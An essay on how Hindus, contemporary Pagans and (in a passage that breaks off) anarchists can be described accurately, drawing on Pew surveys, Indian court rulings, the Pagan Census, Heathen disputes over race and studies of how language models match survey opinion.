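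Many Hindus don't see being Hindu as mainly a matter of religion. In the Pew Research Center's *Religious identity* (2021), 26% of Indian Hindus said it was only a matter of religion, 34% said only ancestry or culture, and 36% said a combination. In the South, 53% said only ancestry or culture. A user who asks what Hindus believe may assume that a set of beliefs makes someone a Hindu, and about a third of Indian Hindus would probably disagree.

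In the same survey, Pew asked Hindus whether they were Vaishnavite, Shaivite or Shakta (devotees chiefly of Vishnu, Shiva or the Goddess), or belonged to some other sect. About half (51%) didn't know their sect, and another 20% said they had none. An assistant that attributed beliefs by strand might describe Hindu theology well, but it would be using labels that fewer than three in ten Indian Hindus apply to themselves.

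Hindus also disagree about how much variation in belief and practice their religion allows. Pew found that 47% thought there was more than one true way to interpret Hinduism and 38% thought there was only one. About half (49%) said that a person who doesn't believe in God can't be a Hindu, while 72% said this of a person who eats beef.

### What the survey misses

The three descriptions of God that respondents could choose from did not include the view that ultimate reality is impersonal, or the view that the gods people worship are real at one level but not at another. Both views have a long history in Hindu philosophy.

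A translator's choice of word could also raise or lower the share of people who say there are many gods, because Hindi speakers generally use *ishvar* for a supreme lord and *devta* for one deity among many. Pew ran focus groups and a regional pilot and had independent linguists check the translations. These steps should have reduced the risk, but they can't remove it entirely when one English concept has to cover several Indian ones. In its 2024 survey of 36 countries, the Pew Research Center (2025) adapted the word "God" to each country, using as generic a term as possible in East Asia.

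The Indian figures also may not apply to Hindus elsewhere. Evans and colleagues found that 63% of Hindus in Sri Lanka believed in reincarnation, well above either Indian figure. Some 60 million Hindus live outside India, in places as different as Nepal, Bali, Trinidad and New Jersey. A user in Leicester who asks about Hindus may well mean those who live nearby.

Hindus may share practices more widely than beliefs. In India, 85% of Hindus say that a religious burial or cremation for their loved ones is very important, 72% keep a holy basil plant at home, and 65% have bathed in a holy river or other body of water to purify themselves. Nearly all light incense or candles for religious reasons. A person can do all of this without a settled opinion about life after death, so an answer that lists only doctrines leaves out much of what Hindus have in common.

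### The Supreme Court's definition

In India the question of who is a Hindu has legal consequences. In 1947 a Bombay law opened Hindu temples to Harijans, then a common name for people whom other Hindus had treated as untouchable. Many now call themselves Dalits. The Satsangis, followers of the religious leader Swaminarayan, who died in 1830, wanted to keep Harijans who didn't belong to their sect out of their temples in and around Ahmedabad. They sued in January 1948, arguing that the law didn't apply to them because theirs was a separate religion. They said that people became Satsangis by initiation, not by birth, and that the temples existed for the worship of Swaminarayan himself.

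Chief Justice Gajendragadkar (1966) rejected the Satsangis' argument for a five-judge Supreme Court bench in *Sastri Yagnapurushadji And Others vs Muldas Brudardas Vaishya And Another*. He admitted that Hinduism was difficult, if not impossible, to define. Hindus have no single prophet, god, dogma or set of rites, he wrote, so the most one could say was that Hinduism was "a way of life and nothing more".

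The court still needed a test, and it took a "working formula" from the nationalist leader B. G. Tilak. Tilak thought the distinguishing features of Hinduism were reverence for the Vedas (the oldest Hindu scriptures), recognition that there are many ways to salvation, and acceptance that there are many gods to worship. Gajendragadkar added that all the systems of Hindu philosophy believe in rebirth. Swaminarayan had revered the Vedas, followed the medieval philosopher Ramanuja and taught that devotion to Krishna leads to liberation. The court concluded that he was a Hindu saint and that the temples were Hindu temples, which Harijans had a right to enter.

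Parts of this description don't fit well with what Hindus told Pew half a century later. The court was describing schools of thought, while Pew surveyed individuals, so all the philosophical systems can teach rebirth even though most Hindus in the 2021 study didn't say they believed in it. Gajendragadkar also wrote that Hindu philosophy left no room for excluding any idea as heretical, but nearly half of Indian Hindus told Pew that a person who rejects belief in God cannot be Hindu.

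The formula doesn't fit all of the court's own examples. Gajendragadkar listed the Buddha, Mahavira (whom the court called the founder of Jainism) and Basava, who founded the Lingayats, among the reformers whose teachings stayed within a broadly defined Hinduism. Buddhists and Jains don't accept the authority of the Vedas, and neither do many Lingayats, some of whom now campaign for recognition as a separate religion.

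These problems matter less for a legal test than for a creed. The judges had to decide who came under a particular law, and a narrow definition would have let any sect shut out Harijans by declaring itself a new religion. Indian family law is broader still. The Hindu Marriage Act of 1955 applies to Buddhists, Jains and Sikhs and, with some exceptions, to anyone else domiciled in India who isn't a Muslim, Christian, Parsi or Jew. An atheist who has never entered a temple can be a Hindu under that Act, so it would be a mistake to infer anyone's beliefs from it.

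The court also rejected the account that the Satsangis who sued gave of their own sect. It attributed their fears to superstition, ignorance and a misunderstanding of Swaminarayan's teaching. The ruling was a victory for social equality, but those members did not recognise its description of the sect. They may not have spoken for all Satsangis, though. Muldas Vaishya, the Dalit leader on the other side of the case, maintained that many Satsangis favoured letting Harijans in.

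*Defining Religion* (Sen 2006) attributes the court's readiness to define Hinduism partly to the Indian constitution, which guarantees freedom of religion but allows the state to reform Hindu institutions. Later judges applied the phrase "way of life" to election law, which forbids candidates to seek votes on the ground of religion. In 1995 the court held that a candidate who spoke of Hindutva, or Hinduness, was not necessarily breaking this rule, because the word could refer to the way of life of the Indian people. Canopy Forum, an online publication on law and religion, links the idea that Hinduism isn't really a religion to a right-wing view of Hinduism as the expression of India's civilisation.

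An assistant that calls Hinduism "a way of life, not a religion" repeats a phrase that many Hindus use sincerely but that has a political history. It also contradicts the 62% of Indian Hindus who told Pew that being Hindu was at least partly a matter of religion.

### One religion or several

"Hindu" began as a Persian word for people who lived around the river Indus, whatever their beliefs. English writers began to use the word "Hindooism" in the late eighteenth century. Scholars disagree about whether these writers were naming an existing religion or helping to create one.

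Heinrich von Stietencron, a German historian of Indian religions, argued from the 1980s that Europeans had mistaken a family of religions for a single one. Vaishnavas and Shaivas worship different supreme gods and have different scriptures and rituals. Von Stietencron compared them to Judaism, Christianity and Islam, which also share a region of origin and much of their history. If he is right, a good answer to "What do Hindus believe?" would begin by separating the religions, as would a good answer to "What do Jews, Christians and Muslims believe?"

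David Lorenzen, a historian of medieval India, argued in his 1999 article "Who Invented Hinduism?" against the claim that the British invented it. In his account, Hindus became more conscious of sharing a religion between about 1200 and 1500, through rivalry with Muslims. Poets of the period, such as Kabir, wrote of Hindus and "Turks" as followers of competing faiths, long before the colonial censuses.

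The two scholars used partly different criteria. Von Stietencron gave most weight to theology and ritual, and Lorenzen to whether people saw themselves as belonging together. By Lorenzen's criterion, Pew's finding on sects supports treating Hinduism as a single religion today, because almost everyone in the Hindu sample accepted the name "Hindu" and most did not identify with a sect. The finding is weaker evidence about practice, since a woman may worship in a Vaishnava temple all her life without calling herself a Vaishnava.

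The American scholar Wendy Doniger preferred a polythetic description of Hinduism, in which no single feature is essential. In *The Hindus: An Alternative History* (2009), she pictured features such as belief in karma, reverence for the Vedas, vegetarianism and the worship of particular gods as overlapping circles with no area common to them all. This description fits Pew's results better than Tilak's formula does, but it makes it harder to explain why a given person is not Hindu.

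In *The Hindus: An Alternative History*, Wendy Doniger wrote at length about women and low-caste people, who often get little attention in the Sanskrit texts written by Brahmin men. A Hindu campaign group sued, claiming that the book insulted Hindus, and in 2014 Penguin India agreed to withdraw it and destroy its remaining copies. Other Hindus protested against the withdrawal. A fair account would have to specify which Hindus took offence, because "Hindus objected to the book" would imply a consensus that didn't exist.

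### A split over God and the self

The strands of Hindu philosophy disagree about the nature of reality as well as which god to worship. Vedanta, an influential group of schools, interprets the Upanishads, the philosophical texts at the end of the Vedas. Its teachers disagree about how the individual self relates to brahman, the ultimate reality.

Shankara, who probably lived in the eighth century, taught Advaita, or non-dualism. In this view the self is identical with brahman, and people and things appear separate only because of ignorance. Liberation comes from the knowledge that there was never a separate self to be liberated. Worship of a personal God can prepare the mind for this knowledge, but it belongs to the level of appearances.

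In the thirteenth century, Madhva taught Dvaita, or dualism. He identified brahman with the god Vishnu and held that God, individual selves and matter are all real and permanently distinct. In his view, selves depend on God and remain separate from him even after liberation, which comes through devotion and Vishnu's grace.

The two schools revere the same scripture but disagree even about its wording. In the Chandogya Upanishad, a father tells his son *tat tvam asi*, "you are that". Advaitins take this to mean that the self is brahman. Because Sanskrit runs words together, Madhva could divide the same sounds differently and read *atat tvam asi*, "you are not that". Most modern scholars reject his division.

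The 1966 judgment understated the split. Gajendragadkar described "monistic idealism" as the general mark of Hindu philosophy and named Madhva alongside Shankara in discussing it. He drew on Sarvepalli Radhakrishnan, a philosopher sympathetic to Advaita who was then president of India. Madhva's central claim is that reality is not one, so his followers have good reason to reject that description.

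Pew's question doesn't distinguish the schools either. A follower of Madhva might choose "only one God" because only Vishnu is supreme, "one God with many manifestations" because Vishnu takes many forms, or "many gods" because lesser deities are real beings. An Advaitin might also choose the second answer, but for different reasons. No comparable survey shows how many Hindus hold either school's position. An assistant can explain both positions accurately and attribute each to its school, but it should not guess percentages or imply that every Hindu has chosen between them.

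### The California textbooks

Disagreements about Hinduism reached the California State Board of Education in 2005, during a review of history textbooks for eleven- and twelve-year-olds. Two Hindu organisations, the Vedic Foundation and the Hindu Education Foundation, proposed many changes. One would have replaced a statement that men in ancient India had many more rights than women with a statement that men and women had different rights and duties. Others would have removed or softened passages on caste.

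Their supporters argued that the books treated Hinduism more harshly than other religions and embarrassed Hindu children in class. Michael Witzel, a Sanskrit scholar at Harvard, organised a letter of protest from academics, who considered many of the changes historically false. Dalit groups told the board that the edits would hide the oppression of their ancestors. The board rejected most of the disputed changes in 2006. The Hindu American Foundation, an advocacy group, then sued, and a judge found that the board had followed improper procedures but allowed the books to remain in use.

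A similar dispute broke out in 2016 over the state's guidelines for teaching history. Hindu organisations objected when a group of scholars proposed replacing some references to ancient India with "South Asia". Dalit activists and their allies campaigned to keep caste in the guidelines. One argument was over whether teachers should present caste only as a social structure or also as a religious belief.

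Each side spoke for "the community", but neither Hindus nor Dalits had voted to authorise either side. They also differed over who belonged to it. Some Dalits consider themselves Hindus and want Hinduism to change. Others follow B. R. Ambedkar, the Dalit lawyer who led the drafting of India's constitution and left Hinduism for Buddhism in 1956. Pew found that 89% of Indian Buddhists are Dalits. A survey of Hindus about caste therefore misses some of the people who object to it most strongly, because they or their parents have left Hinduism.

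Perceptions of caste discrimination also differ by caste. In southern India, 43% of Dalits told Pew that Dalits faced a lot of discrimination, compared with 27% of people in the General Category, which includes the higher castes. Averaging the two figures would hide the disagreement that the textbook campaigners were arguing about.

Advocacy groups can still be useful sources, particularly on what offends their members and why, but their claims about numbers need checking. The Hindu American Foundation cites Pew in arguing that most Hindus aren't polytheists, which is right if "polytheist" refers to belief. But it also says that the "overwhelming majority" see the deities as manifestations of one divinity, which overstates Pew's figure of 61% in India.

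### How closely models match the surveys

An AI model learns from all these kinds of source, so its picture of Hindu opinion could differ from anything Hindus have told interviewers. *Mind the Gap* (Shankar, S P and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with Pew's results for 12 Asian countries and territories, including the survey of India. The models were GPT-4o-Mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash, Llama 3.2, Mistral and Gemma 3, all far behind the leading models of late 2026.

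The researchers gave each model the survey questions in multiple-choice form. They didn't ask it to write an answer, but recorded the probability it assigned to each option and compared these probabilities with the shares of respondents who had chosen the options. For India, they wrote the prompts in English and Hindi. They measured the gap mainly with two statistics, the Jensen-Shannon divergence and the Hellinger distance, both of which run from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for completely different ones. To support these they used a third measure, which they call representativeness. For a single question it is

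1 − W / (N − 1),

where N is the number of options and W is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability would have to move, and how far along the list of options, to turn the model's distribution into the human one. A perfect match scores 1, or 100%. The researchers averaged this score over the questions.

GPT-4o-Mini scored 95.2% for representativeness on non-religious questions and about 90.2% on religious ones. Gemini-2.5-Flash scored 94.6% and about 89.9%. A score of 90% still allows for significant errors. If 40% of people believe in reincarnation and a model gives "yes" and "no" equal probability, it scores 90% on that question, even though it has presented a minority belief as an even split.

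Shankar and colleagues' results support a weaker claim than their conclusion that models consistently misrepresent religious views. In their finer breakdown of the questions, the 95.2% and 94.6% are the scores for questions on government and politics. On other non-religious questions, GPT-4o-Mini scored 92.8% and Gemini scored 89.5%, very slightly below Gemini's score on religion. GPT-4o-Mini did worse on demographic questions (88.8%) than on religion. The researchers found only small shifts for religious questions on the two main statistics. The models matched opinion on politics unusually well, and it isn't clear that religion was especially hard for them.

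The comparison is harder to interpret because the researchers counted a question as religious only if its text contained the word "religion" or "religious". That rule would include a question about the value of religious diversity but exclude one that asked only whether the respondent believed in karma. The scores also combine several countries, so they don't show how well either model matched Hindus in particular.

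Prompts in local languages helped somewhat. When the researchers questioned Gemma 3 about Sri Lanka in Sinhala instead of English, its Jensen-Shannon divergence from public opinion fell from 0.47 to 0.32, but its Hellinger distance fell only from 0.49 to 0.47. Telling a model that it was a citizen of the country also brought its answers closer to the survey. That instruction would be imprecise for Hindu belief, since a citizen of India might instead be Muslim or Sikh.

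In a separate test, GPT-4o-Mini was asked to choose the more plausible of two scenarios about members of Indian religious groups, one favourable and one unfavourable. The researchers converted its choices into ratings like those used for chess players and subtracted each group's favourable rating from its unfavourable one. Shia Muslims scored +28.9 and Sunni Muslims +23.3, meaning the model rated unfavourable scenarios about them as more plausible. Hindus scored −13.0. This is worrying for Muslims and suggests that the model favoured Hindus by comparison, but a flattering picture of a group can be as inaccurate about its beliefs as a hostile one.

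None of these tests measured what a model writes in answer to an open question. A model may assign 40% to "yes" when given the options and still begin its written answer with "Hindus believe in reincarnation", a claim that appears in many of the books it was trained on.

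## Contemporary Paganism and its attempts at common statements

Contemporary Paganism is far younger and smaller than Hinduism, and nobody seems to have interviewed a large random sample of Pagans about what they believe. Anyone describing their beliefs has to rely mainly on questionnaires that Pagans chose to fill in and on Pagan groups' published statements, some of which now carry more authority than their writers ever had.

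### Wiccans, Druids, Heathens and people on their own

Wicca is the best-known form of contemporary Paganism. Gerald Gardner, a retired colonial civil servant, brought it to public attention in England in the 1950s. Early Wiccans worked in covens, small groups that initiate their own members, and many Wiccans today still do. Wiccans celebrate eight seasonal festivals called sabbats, follow the phases of the moon, practise magic and usually honour a goddess and a god. Most call themselves witches, but many witches aren't Wiccans, and some don't regard witchcraft as a religion.

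Modern Druids take inspiration from the priests of the ancient Celts, about whom little reliable evidence survives. Not all Druids today are Pagans. The Order of Bards, Ovates and Druids, which began in England in 1964, has Christian and atheist members. Heathens often honour their gods at a *blót*, where they make offerings, or a *sumbel*, a round of formal toasts. Eclectic Pagans combine elements from several traditions, and solitary Pagans practise alone.

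Solitary practice owes much to the American writer Scott Cunningham. According to the Center for the Study of World Religions' *Scott Cunningham and Solitary Paganism* (2025), Cunningham's guide to solitary Wicca gave step-by-step rituals for every sabbat, and its self-initiation rite let readers become Wiccans without joining a coven. A person can therefore enter the religion without a teacher to pass on its beliefs or check that they share them.

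Many Pagans define themselves more by what they do than by what they believe. In *Are Solitaries The Future Of Paganism?*, the sociologist Helen Berger (2010) describes a group she met in Pennsylvania whose members called themselves a group of solitaries. They gathered for sabbats and took turns leading. The leader used the ritual of his or her own tradition, others added something from theirs, and nobody tried to correct anyone else's spirituality. Ár nDraíocht Féin, an American Druid church, formalizes a similar arrangement by giving its groups a common order of ritual but no common creed.

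Pagan attitudes to myth also make belief less central. RE Online's *Worldviews religions*, a resource for British teachers, explains that for Pagans, asking whether a story really happened misses the point. Some of their stories come from nineteenth- and twentieth-century books, and younger Pagans borrow from films and television. When a user asks what Pagans believe, an assistant may need to explain that many Pagans would rather describe their rituals.

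### The Rede and the threefold law

The Wiccan Rede, "An it harm none, do what ye will", is the closest thing Wicca has to a shared ethical rule. "An" is an old word for "if", and "rede" means advice. Doreen Valiente, who had been Gardner's high priestess and wrote much of Wicca's liturgy, quoted it in a speech in 1964. Taken literally, the Rede permits anything harmless but gives no guidance when every choice will hurt somebody. Wiccans disagree about how far it extends, for example whether it forbids eating meat or cursing a violent man.

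The threefold law holds that whatever people send out, good or bad, returns to them three times over. Gardner's novel *High Magic's Aid* (1949) contains an early version, in which a new witch learns to repay good threefold. Later writers turned this duty into something more like a law of nature. Valiente came to reject the threefold law, and told a Pagan Federation conference in 1997 that she saw no reason for a special law of karma to apply only to witches.

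Many Wiccans accept the Rede, and fewer accept the threefold law. Heathens and Druids generally have other sources for their ethics, but eclectic Pagans often borrow both Wiccan teachings. An assistant that tells a user "Pagans believe that what you do comes back three times" attributes to people in several other religions a teaching that one of Wicca's founders disputed.

### How 73 witches came to speak for everyone

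In the early 1970s Carl Weschcke, a Wiccan priest who ran the occult publisher Llewellyn in Minnesota, wanted a common statement that would dispel myths about witchcraft and separate it from Satanism in the public mind. Occult World's *Council of American Witches* describes how 73 Wiccans from various traditions met in Minneapolis in the autumn of 1973, formed the council and began to collect statements of principle from around the country. They found many differences, but by April 1974 they had agreed on thirteen principles, which Weschcke drafted. Refinery29 dates the council's only meeting to that April and reports that the council disbanded shortly afterwards.

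The Council of American Witches' *Principles of Wiccan Belief* (1974) is fairly general. The Council's members practise rites in tune with the moon and the seasons, try to live in ecological balance, and see the creative power of the universe as appearing through masculine and feminine polarity. They do not worship Satan or accept the idea of absolute evil, and debates about the history of the Craft do not threaten them. However, the principle about polarity would suit a traditional coven better than Dianic Wicca, a feminist strand whose followers worship mainly or only the Goddess.

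The council was modest about its authority. In the preamble, reproduced in the Council of American Witches' *Principles of Wicca*, its members say that they are defining witchcraft for American needs and owe allegiance to no person. Later writers dropped these limits one by one:

- In 1978 the US Army put the principles in a handbook for chaplains, according to *Stoke the Fires* (2011), an appeal to re-form the council. Chaplains needed something to consult when a soldier turned out to be a witch, and the handbook gave the text an official setting.
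- The appeal itself describes the principles as an outline of the common practices of "Neopagan religions in North America". The original title mentioned only Wiccan belief.
- A text in the online Sacred Texts collection tells readers that the council set out to determine what all witches have in common. It then gives a different list, which starts with love and a version of the Rede.

These writers presented a statement by 73 people as a summary of what all witches believe, and in one case the statement itself was different. They needn't have been dishonest, since each seems to have wanted a short, quotable answer, which the council had produced.

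Language models face the same problem on a larger scale. A model trained on hundreds of web pages that repeat the thirteen principles could mistake the repetition for widespread agreement, although all the pages go back to one draft. An assistant can still use the document if it explains that a short-lived council of 73 American Wiccans adopted it in 1974 and that many witches have quoted it since. Jesterbear's *The 13 Principles of the Council of American Witches, 1974* is suitably cautious in noting that many witches embrace "some or all" of the principles.

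### The Pagan Federation's three principles

The Pagan Federation, a British organisation that dates from 1971, has a better claim to represent a group of Pagans, because its members must subscribe to its principles. These are love for and kinship with nature, a positive morality of individual responsibility, and recognition of a divine reality that transcends gender and has both female and male aspects. In Margaret Gilbert's terms, the members jointly accept these principles, but that acceptance does not extend to Pagans who have not joined. The organisation states that it does not "presume to represent all Pagans".

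Pagan Federation International, its overseas branch, is even more careful. It explains that the principles are not a definitive creed and that each is open to a range of reasonable interpretations. The Rede appears under the second principle only as an illustration of that principle's approach to ethics. The organisation adds that honouring the gods tends to matter more to modern Pagans than speculating about their precise nature.

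Someone quoting the principles can easily leave out these qualifications. A version in Occult World's *Pagan Federation* calls the Rede "The Pagan Ethic", which makes a Wiccan maxim sound binding on every Pagan. The Wiccan flavour of the Federation's principles is unsurprising, since its journal, now *Pagan Dawn*, was originally *The Wiccan*.

Even love of nature has been difficult to put into a common statement. When a group of Pagans invited *Public Comments* on a draft of a joint statement about the environment, Eilidh nic Sidheag warned that some Heathens might not share its language of nature as sacred. She wrote that they did emphasise kinship with nature, and that this should not count as a weaker commitment, since kinship is often very important to Heathens. The Federation's first principle also uses the word "kinship", and a summary that replaced it with "Pagans worship nature" would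 lose her distinction between feeling kinship with nature and holding it sacred.

### What Pagans take the gods to be

Pagan Federation International's third principle covers pantheism, animism, several kinds of polytheism, and monotheism with a Goddess, and it allows for other views.

Some Pagans hold that the gods are separate beings, so Odin is not another name for Zeus. Writers often call this view hard polytheism. It is common among Heathens, members of Ár nDraíocht Féin, and people who try to reconstruct Greek, Roman or Egyptian religion.

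Traditional Wiccans more often honour a God and a Goddess. Many regard the deities of different cultures as aspects of these two, as did the British occultist Dion Fortune, who wrote that all the gods are one god and all the goddesses one goddess. Cunningham's guide also presents a God and a Goddess, and it helped spread this theology among people who had never met a coven.

A third view uses the psychologist Carl Jung's concept of archetypes and treats gods as patterns in the human mind. Vivianne Crowley, a Wiccan priestess and psychologist, has interpreted Wiccan ritual in this way. Some Pagans who talk about archetypes mean that the gods are only psychological, while others think the mind is where people meet something real.

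Non-theist Pagans keep the festivals and rituals but do not believe in literal gods. Mark Green founded one such movement, Atheopaganism, and John Halstead, who helped draft the environmental statement, edited the collection *Godless Paganism* (2016). The Federation's requirement to recognise "the Divine" would be an obstacle for some non-theists unless they understood it as a metaphor.

The four positions occur across the strands. A hard polytheist, a Jungian and an atheist can stand in the same Wiccan circle and address the Goddess in the same words. "Wiccans worship a God and a Goddess" is a fair description of most Wiccan liturgy, but an assistant shouldn't use it as evidence of what each participant thinks they are addressing.

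Pagans sometimes overlook this variety. In *Sacred Cycle*, a Pagan writer doubts reincarnation, the Summerland and the soul, and expects to return to the soil and become part of a tree. Yet the next paragraph describes how "all Wiccans and other Pagans" view life and death.

### The Pagan Census

The most detailed numbers come from two surveys by Berger and her collaborators. She wrote the first with Andras Corban Arthen, a witch who directed the EarthSpirit Community, a large Pagan network, and they distributed it in the United States between 1993 and 1995. *Voices from the Pagan Census* (Berger, Leach and Shaffer, 2003) analyses more than 2,000 responses. The second survey went online about fifteen years later and received over 8,000 responses from 59 countries, over 6,000 of them from the United States. It is the main source for *Solitary Pagans* (Berger, 2019).

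| | Pagan Census | Pagan Census Revisited |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | More than 2,000 | More than 8,000 |
| Practise alone | 51% | 79% |
| Most common label | Wiccan | Eclectic (53%) |
| Chose "Wiccan" | Not comparable | 38% |

Respondents to the second survey could choose more than one label, so the shares add up to more than 100%. Of these respondents, 22% said they were spiritual but disliked labels. Berger connects the rise of eclectic Paganism with the decline of group training, which only 36% of respondents had received. She also found that solitary Pagans are less isolated than the word suggests. Almost three-quarters of all respondents had practised in a group at some time, and two-thirds met other Pagans for spiritual activities at least once a year.

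The original questionnaire shows how hard it was to ask about belief. *Pagan Census Project* (Arthen and Berger, 1993) offered 21 labels, including atheist, Christian, Buddhist and Satanist, and let people rank several. It asked separately about life after death and reincarnation, and people could answer "yes", "no" or "not sure". It then asked how likely each of ten pictures of the afterlife was, such as a paradise of pleasures or a pale, shadowy existence, but none of the ten described rebirth. The organisers had taken these questions from a national survey to compare Pagans with other Americans, and they apologised for the assumptions in the wording.

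One survey respondent, whose completed form is now in a university archive, had become interested after reading Robert Graves's *The White Goddess* around 1972 and thinking, "Wow, a religion for poets!" After filling in pages of boxes, this person wrote that the survey had little to do with Wicca "as practiced and experienced". The complaint was partly about the survey's categories, which can produce accurate percentages and still describe a religion in terms its members don't recognise.

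Berger acknowledges another limitation of the surveys, which is that neither is a census or a random sample, despite their names. The first was a snowball sample, in which respondents and organisations pass the form on to others. Later, the publisher Llewellyn asked readers of its blog to take an updated census by Berger and colleagues and to send it to Pagan friends. A publisher's readers are more likely than other Pagans to have found the religion through books, so recruiting this way could inflate the share who say they did. In the second survey that share was 37%, more than for any other source.

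An invented example shows how large such an error can be. Suppose that 20% of Pagans work in groups and 80% alone, but that group members, who hear about the survey from friends, are three times as likely to answer. Their share of the responses would be

(0.2 × 3) / (0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1) = 0.6 / 1.4 ≈ 43%,

more than double the true figure. More responses wouldn't fix this. With 8,000 respondents the random error would be only about one percentage point, and the survey would report the wrong number very precisely. Moving from paper to the internet may have changed the bias too, since solitary Pagans are easier to reach online. Some of the rise from 51% to 79% could come from this, although Berger's explanation, that books and the internet made solitary practice easier, is plausible in its own right.

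Ordinary opinion polls avoid self-selection but reach hardly any Pagans. Barna Group, an American polling company, interviewed more than 4,200 adults in 2008, and about a tenth of one per cent of them, or roughly four people, were Wiccans. At that rate, finding 1,000 Wiccans would take about a million interviews.

Even the number of Pagans is uncertain. The Wild Hunt's *Estimating growing number of US Pagans* (2019) cites a national survey that found about 340,000 Pagans and 342,000 Wiccans in 2008, while The Pluralism Project's *Contemporary Resurgence in America* cites an estimate of over a million from the same year. The total depends partly on whom researchers count. *How Many “Pagans” Are There?* lists options ranging from only formal initiates to self-initiated readers of books or anyone who regularly attends open rituals.

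An assistant can use Berger's surveys if it attributes the figures to respondents and mentions how they came to take part. On the afterlife, the scholarly chapter *Do Pagans Believe in Reincarnation or Life after Death?* sensibly uses words such as "some" and "many", which need less precise evidence than figures do.

### Folkish and inclusive Heathens

The sharpest dispute over who belongs in Paganism concerns race. Inclusive Heathens hold that anyone may honour the Norse and Germanic gods, while "folkish" Heathens connect the religion with northern European ancestry. The Southern Poverty Law Center's *Asatru Folk Assembly* traces organised folkish Heathenry in the United States to Stephen McNallen, who founded the Viking Brotherhood in 1969, and Else Christensen, a Danish immigrant who set up the Odinist Fellowship in Florida. McNallen later founded the Asatru Folk Assembly, now the best-known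 folkish group. The Center, a civil rights organisation, lists it as a hate group.

In August 2016 the Asatru Folk Assembly published a statement that praised masculine men, feminine women and white children. Hrafnar, an inclusive group in California, took this to mean that the Assembly's halls were open only to heterosexual, cisgender people of solely European descent, and reported that moderators deleted replies that argued for inclusion. Within weeks, other Heathens responded with Declaration 127, named after a stanza of the Old Norse poem *Hávamál* that tells readers to speak out against wrongdoing. The organisations that signed it refused to promote or associate with the Assembly while it kept its discriminatory policies.

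The Troth, a large inclusive Heathen organisation, later polled its members about signing a revised version and a companion text, the Declaration of Deeds, and reports almost unanimous support. Some Heathens considered the declaration too weak. The Troth's *Declaration 127* includes the objection that denouncing the Assembly achieves nothing unless inclusive Heathens also write and publish enough to define the religion themselves. Others criticised the declaration for singling out one organisation.

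The opposition extends beyond the United States and beyond Heathens. When the Assembly planned an event at Stonehenge in 2023, over 40 British Pagan and Heathen groups agreed a joint statement against it, according to the Pagan Federation's *An update regarding the proposed Asatru Folk Assembly Winter Nights event*. The Assembly has still kept growing. It dedicated its fifth temple, in Ohio, in December 2025, according to the encyclopedia article *Asatru Folk Assembly*.

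How much an assistant should say about the dispute depends on the question. It may not need to come up when someone asks which gods Heathens honour, but it does when they ask whether anybody can become a Heathen, because the factions disagree about that. A newcomer looking for a local group could otherwise contact one that would exclude their family. Leaving out the folkish faction would make Heathenry look more welcoming than it is, but opening a general description with it would suggest that the typical Heathen is a racist, which is the impression the signatories were trying to correct.

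The assistant also has to be careful about how many Heathens it says hold each view. The declarations show how many organisations support them, but many Heathens belong to none, and The Troth's poll covered only its own members. The Assembly's five temples show that it has money and determination, but not what share of Heathens agree with it. The evidence supports saying that many Heathen organisations have publicly rejected the folkish position, that a smaller but established set of groups holds it, and that nobody has a reliable count. Heathens also hold more than two positions. The Swedish scholar Mattias Gardell distinguished militant racists from people who think the religion belongs to an ethnic heritage but reject racial hatred. Many inclusive Heathens think this distinction is too generous.

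Insider recognition is not a sufficient test of a description here. In its Declaration of Purpose, the Asatru Folk Assembly (2004) called on people of "all cultures and races" to resist becoming interchangeable economic units. A member might well approve of a description that quoted this and left out the membership policy, but it would badly misinform the reader. An assistant should give the group's reasons in terms its members would accept, and state its rules about who may join even if members dislike the wording. It can then report what other Heathens think of those rules.

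### What Pagans say about AI

The Wild Hunt, a Pagan news site, covered AI several times in 2026. In November its editor, Tejeda y Moreno, noted in *OpenAI's Religion Report But No Breakdown for Pagan Requests* (2026) that OpenAI counts more than 70 million requests about religion to ChatGPT each week but doesn't explain how it recognises those about Paganism and witchcraft. The method could affect the total considerably, because a classifier that relies on mentions of churches and scriptures might label a question about candles for a full-moon ritual as home decoration.

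Pagans also worry about the texts that models will learn from. The Wild Hunt's *Study Reports AI-Generated Books Flood Witchcraft and Religious Publishing* (2026) reported that witchcraft was among the religious categories with the highest rates of books that were probably AI-generated. Paganism is especially exposed to this because so many people enter it through a beginner's book and have no teacher to point out mistakes. In The Wild Hunt's *AI biases, “hallucinations” and the larger implications* (2023), the author Ivo Dominguez Jr. warned of a glut of poor introductory books. Michelle Belanger, also an author, expected AI to give Pagan subjects a white, colonial and Christianised slant, and pointed out that errors in a herbal remedy or an incense blend could be dangerous. If later models train on such books, the books' mistakes could start to look like well-attested Pagan tradition.

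Another fear concerns the word "witchcraft". The Wild Hunt's *AI Therapy, the Return of Ritual Abuse Narratives* (2026) discussed reports that some people in Britain had contacted abuse charities after talking to chatbots. One charity had received about 36,700 calls over nine years, of which about 1,310 mentioned organised ritual abuse. Only some of these callers mentioned AI, so the figures don't show that chatbots caused the increase in such reports. The site was concerned that people discussing "witchcraft" abuse often confuse crimes with Pagan religion, as happened during the Satanic Panic of the 1980s and 1990s.

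The closest thing to a test of AI descriptions is an old, informal one in The Wild Hunt. *What does AI think of us?* (2023) asked ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Microsoft's Bing Chat about witchcraft and Heathenism. Bing defined witchcraft as magic "especially for evil purposes" and claimed that Heathens, unlike Pagans, regard humans as the dominant species on Earth. The article concluded that Bing's answers needed improvement but found the other two chatbots' answers clear and nuanced.

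That verdict was generous. Bard called both religions beautiful and explained that everyone practises differently, which is pleasant but close to a blanket disclaimer. ChatGPT correctly described Heathenry as diverse and decentralised and mentioned its appeal to people of northern European ancestry, but it did not mention that Heathens were fighting over whether ancestry should matter. All three systems are long out of date. The writer also suspected that rarer traditions get worse answers, but admitted that this suspicion rested on a few random observations.

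No systematic test of how models describe Pagan beliefs seems to exist. Israelsen, Carty and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith*, tested 20 models on conversions between 14 religious identities, none of them Pagan. The Wild Hunt's article on that research, *Study Finds AI Often Omits Religious Perspectives in Ethical Questions*, noted that the researchers' consortium had left for future study how accurately models describe Pagan and other minority traditions.

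## Anarchism and the dispute over who counts as an anarchist

Anarchism is a family of political ideas and movements that reject or doubt the authority of the state. Nobody has the authority to settle its doctrine, and many anarchists would object on principle to any attempt. There is little survey evidence on what anarchists think, so an assistant describing their beliefs has to rely mainly on books, pamphlets and records of meetings, whose writers disagreed about property, organisation and which of them were anarchists.

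### Property, organisation and violence

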